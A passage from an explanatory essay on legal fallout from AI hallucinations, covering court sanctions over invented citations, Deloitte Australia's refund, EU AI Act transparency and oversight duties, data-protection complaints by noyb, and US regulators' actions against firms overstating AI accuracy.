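Later penalties have been larger. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who copied its citations into a brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. In May 2025, the retired judge overseeing the dispute ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100. He wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked up the cases to learn more. If he hadn't looked them up, the other side could have lost because of invented law, even though it hadn't used a chatbot.

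The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a party relied on hallucinated material, usually false citations. It had 116 cases in May 2025, according to Willison (2025), and about 712 by the end of that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). That is an average of about five new cases a day since the end of 2025.

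The count includes people who represented themselves, not only lawyers. It doesn't measure how often legal filings contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opposing parties checking more carefully. Still, the number kept rising even after Mata had become a standard cautionary tale.

Software made for lawyers doesn't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve real documents. It also describes a new court rule requiring verification that the authorities cited in filings "exist and are accurately cited". Accurate citation matters because a real case can be as misleading as an invented one if the brief misstates what it decided.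 In one British immigration case that Charlotin lists, the tribunal found one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones, and referred the lawyer to a professional regulator.

Consultants face no rule quite like the one for court filings, but their clients can ask for a refund. In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a review of a welfare compliance system to the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

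In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The government department maintained that the findings and recommendations hadn't changed. That may be so, but a reader who finds invented sources has good reason to doubt the rest. Disclosing the use of AI in the first version would have been more honest, but Deloitte would still have been responsible for the references, because the client had paid for work it could rely on.

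### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. People sometimes mistake this for a duty to warn about errors, but a chatbot can meet the requirement by saying it is an AI and still give the wrong refund policy.

The Act's rules on human oversight are more demanding but cover fewer systems. They apply to "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for credit or public benefits. An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside this group. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and it mentions the danger of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.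 These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers have moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Even when the duties apply, appointing a reviewer without giving them time to check answers would satisfy the duties only formally, since trained experts often miss a machine's mistakes. The Act also gives little direct help to people harmed by a false statement. The Munich court found that the Act only allowed the publishers to complain to a regulator, so the court decided the case under ordinary German law.

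Product liability may help with physical harm. The EU's revised directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude its liability to an injured person. But it covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, not a damaged reputation or an overpriced ticket. It also excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so courts will have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or just false information.

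Consumer law can require a warning where the AI Act doesn't. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to clearer warnings. So a company may be legally required to show a disclaimer that gives it little protection if somebody sues.

Individuals in Europe can also use data-protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate. The Munich publishers couldn't, because the law protects people, not companies. In 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint over ChatGPT's wrong answers about a public figure's date of birth. OpenAI had replied that it couldn't correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person.

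A second complaint from noyb, in March 2025, concerned a far more serious error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT about himself, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made the rest more believable to anyone who knew him. noyb argued that a company can't meet its duty of accuracy by adding a notice that the information may be false. This reading of the law is persuasive because the duty concerns the data, not what readers think of them. But the duty is hard to apply to a model, which stores no record of Holmen that an engineer could correct.

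American regulators have mostly acted against companies that overstated what their products could do. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, acted against DoNotPay for claiming to offer a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the order became final in early 2025. The agency also acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent tests found the tool was right 53% of the time.

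The case most directly about hallucination involved Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a system for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it arrived at such figures. By the same calculation as for Nolla's acne cases, a company would need about 300,000 carefully checked summaries with no severe errors to support that claim.
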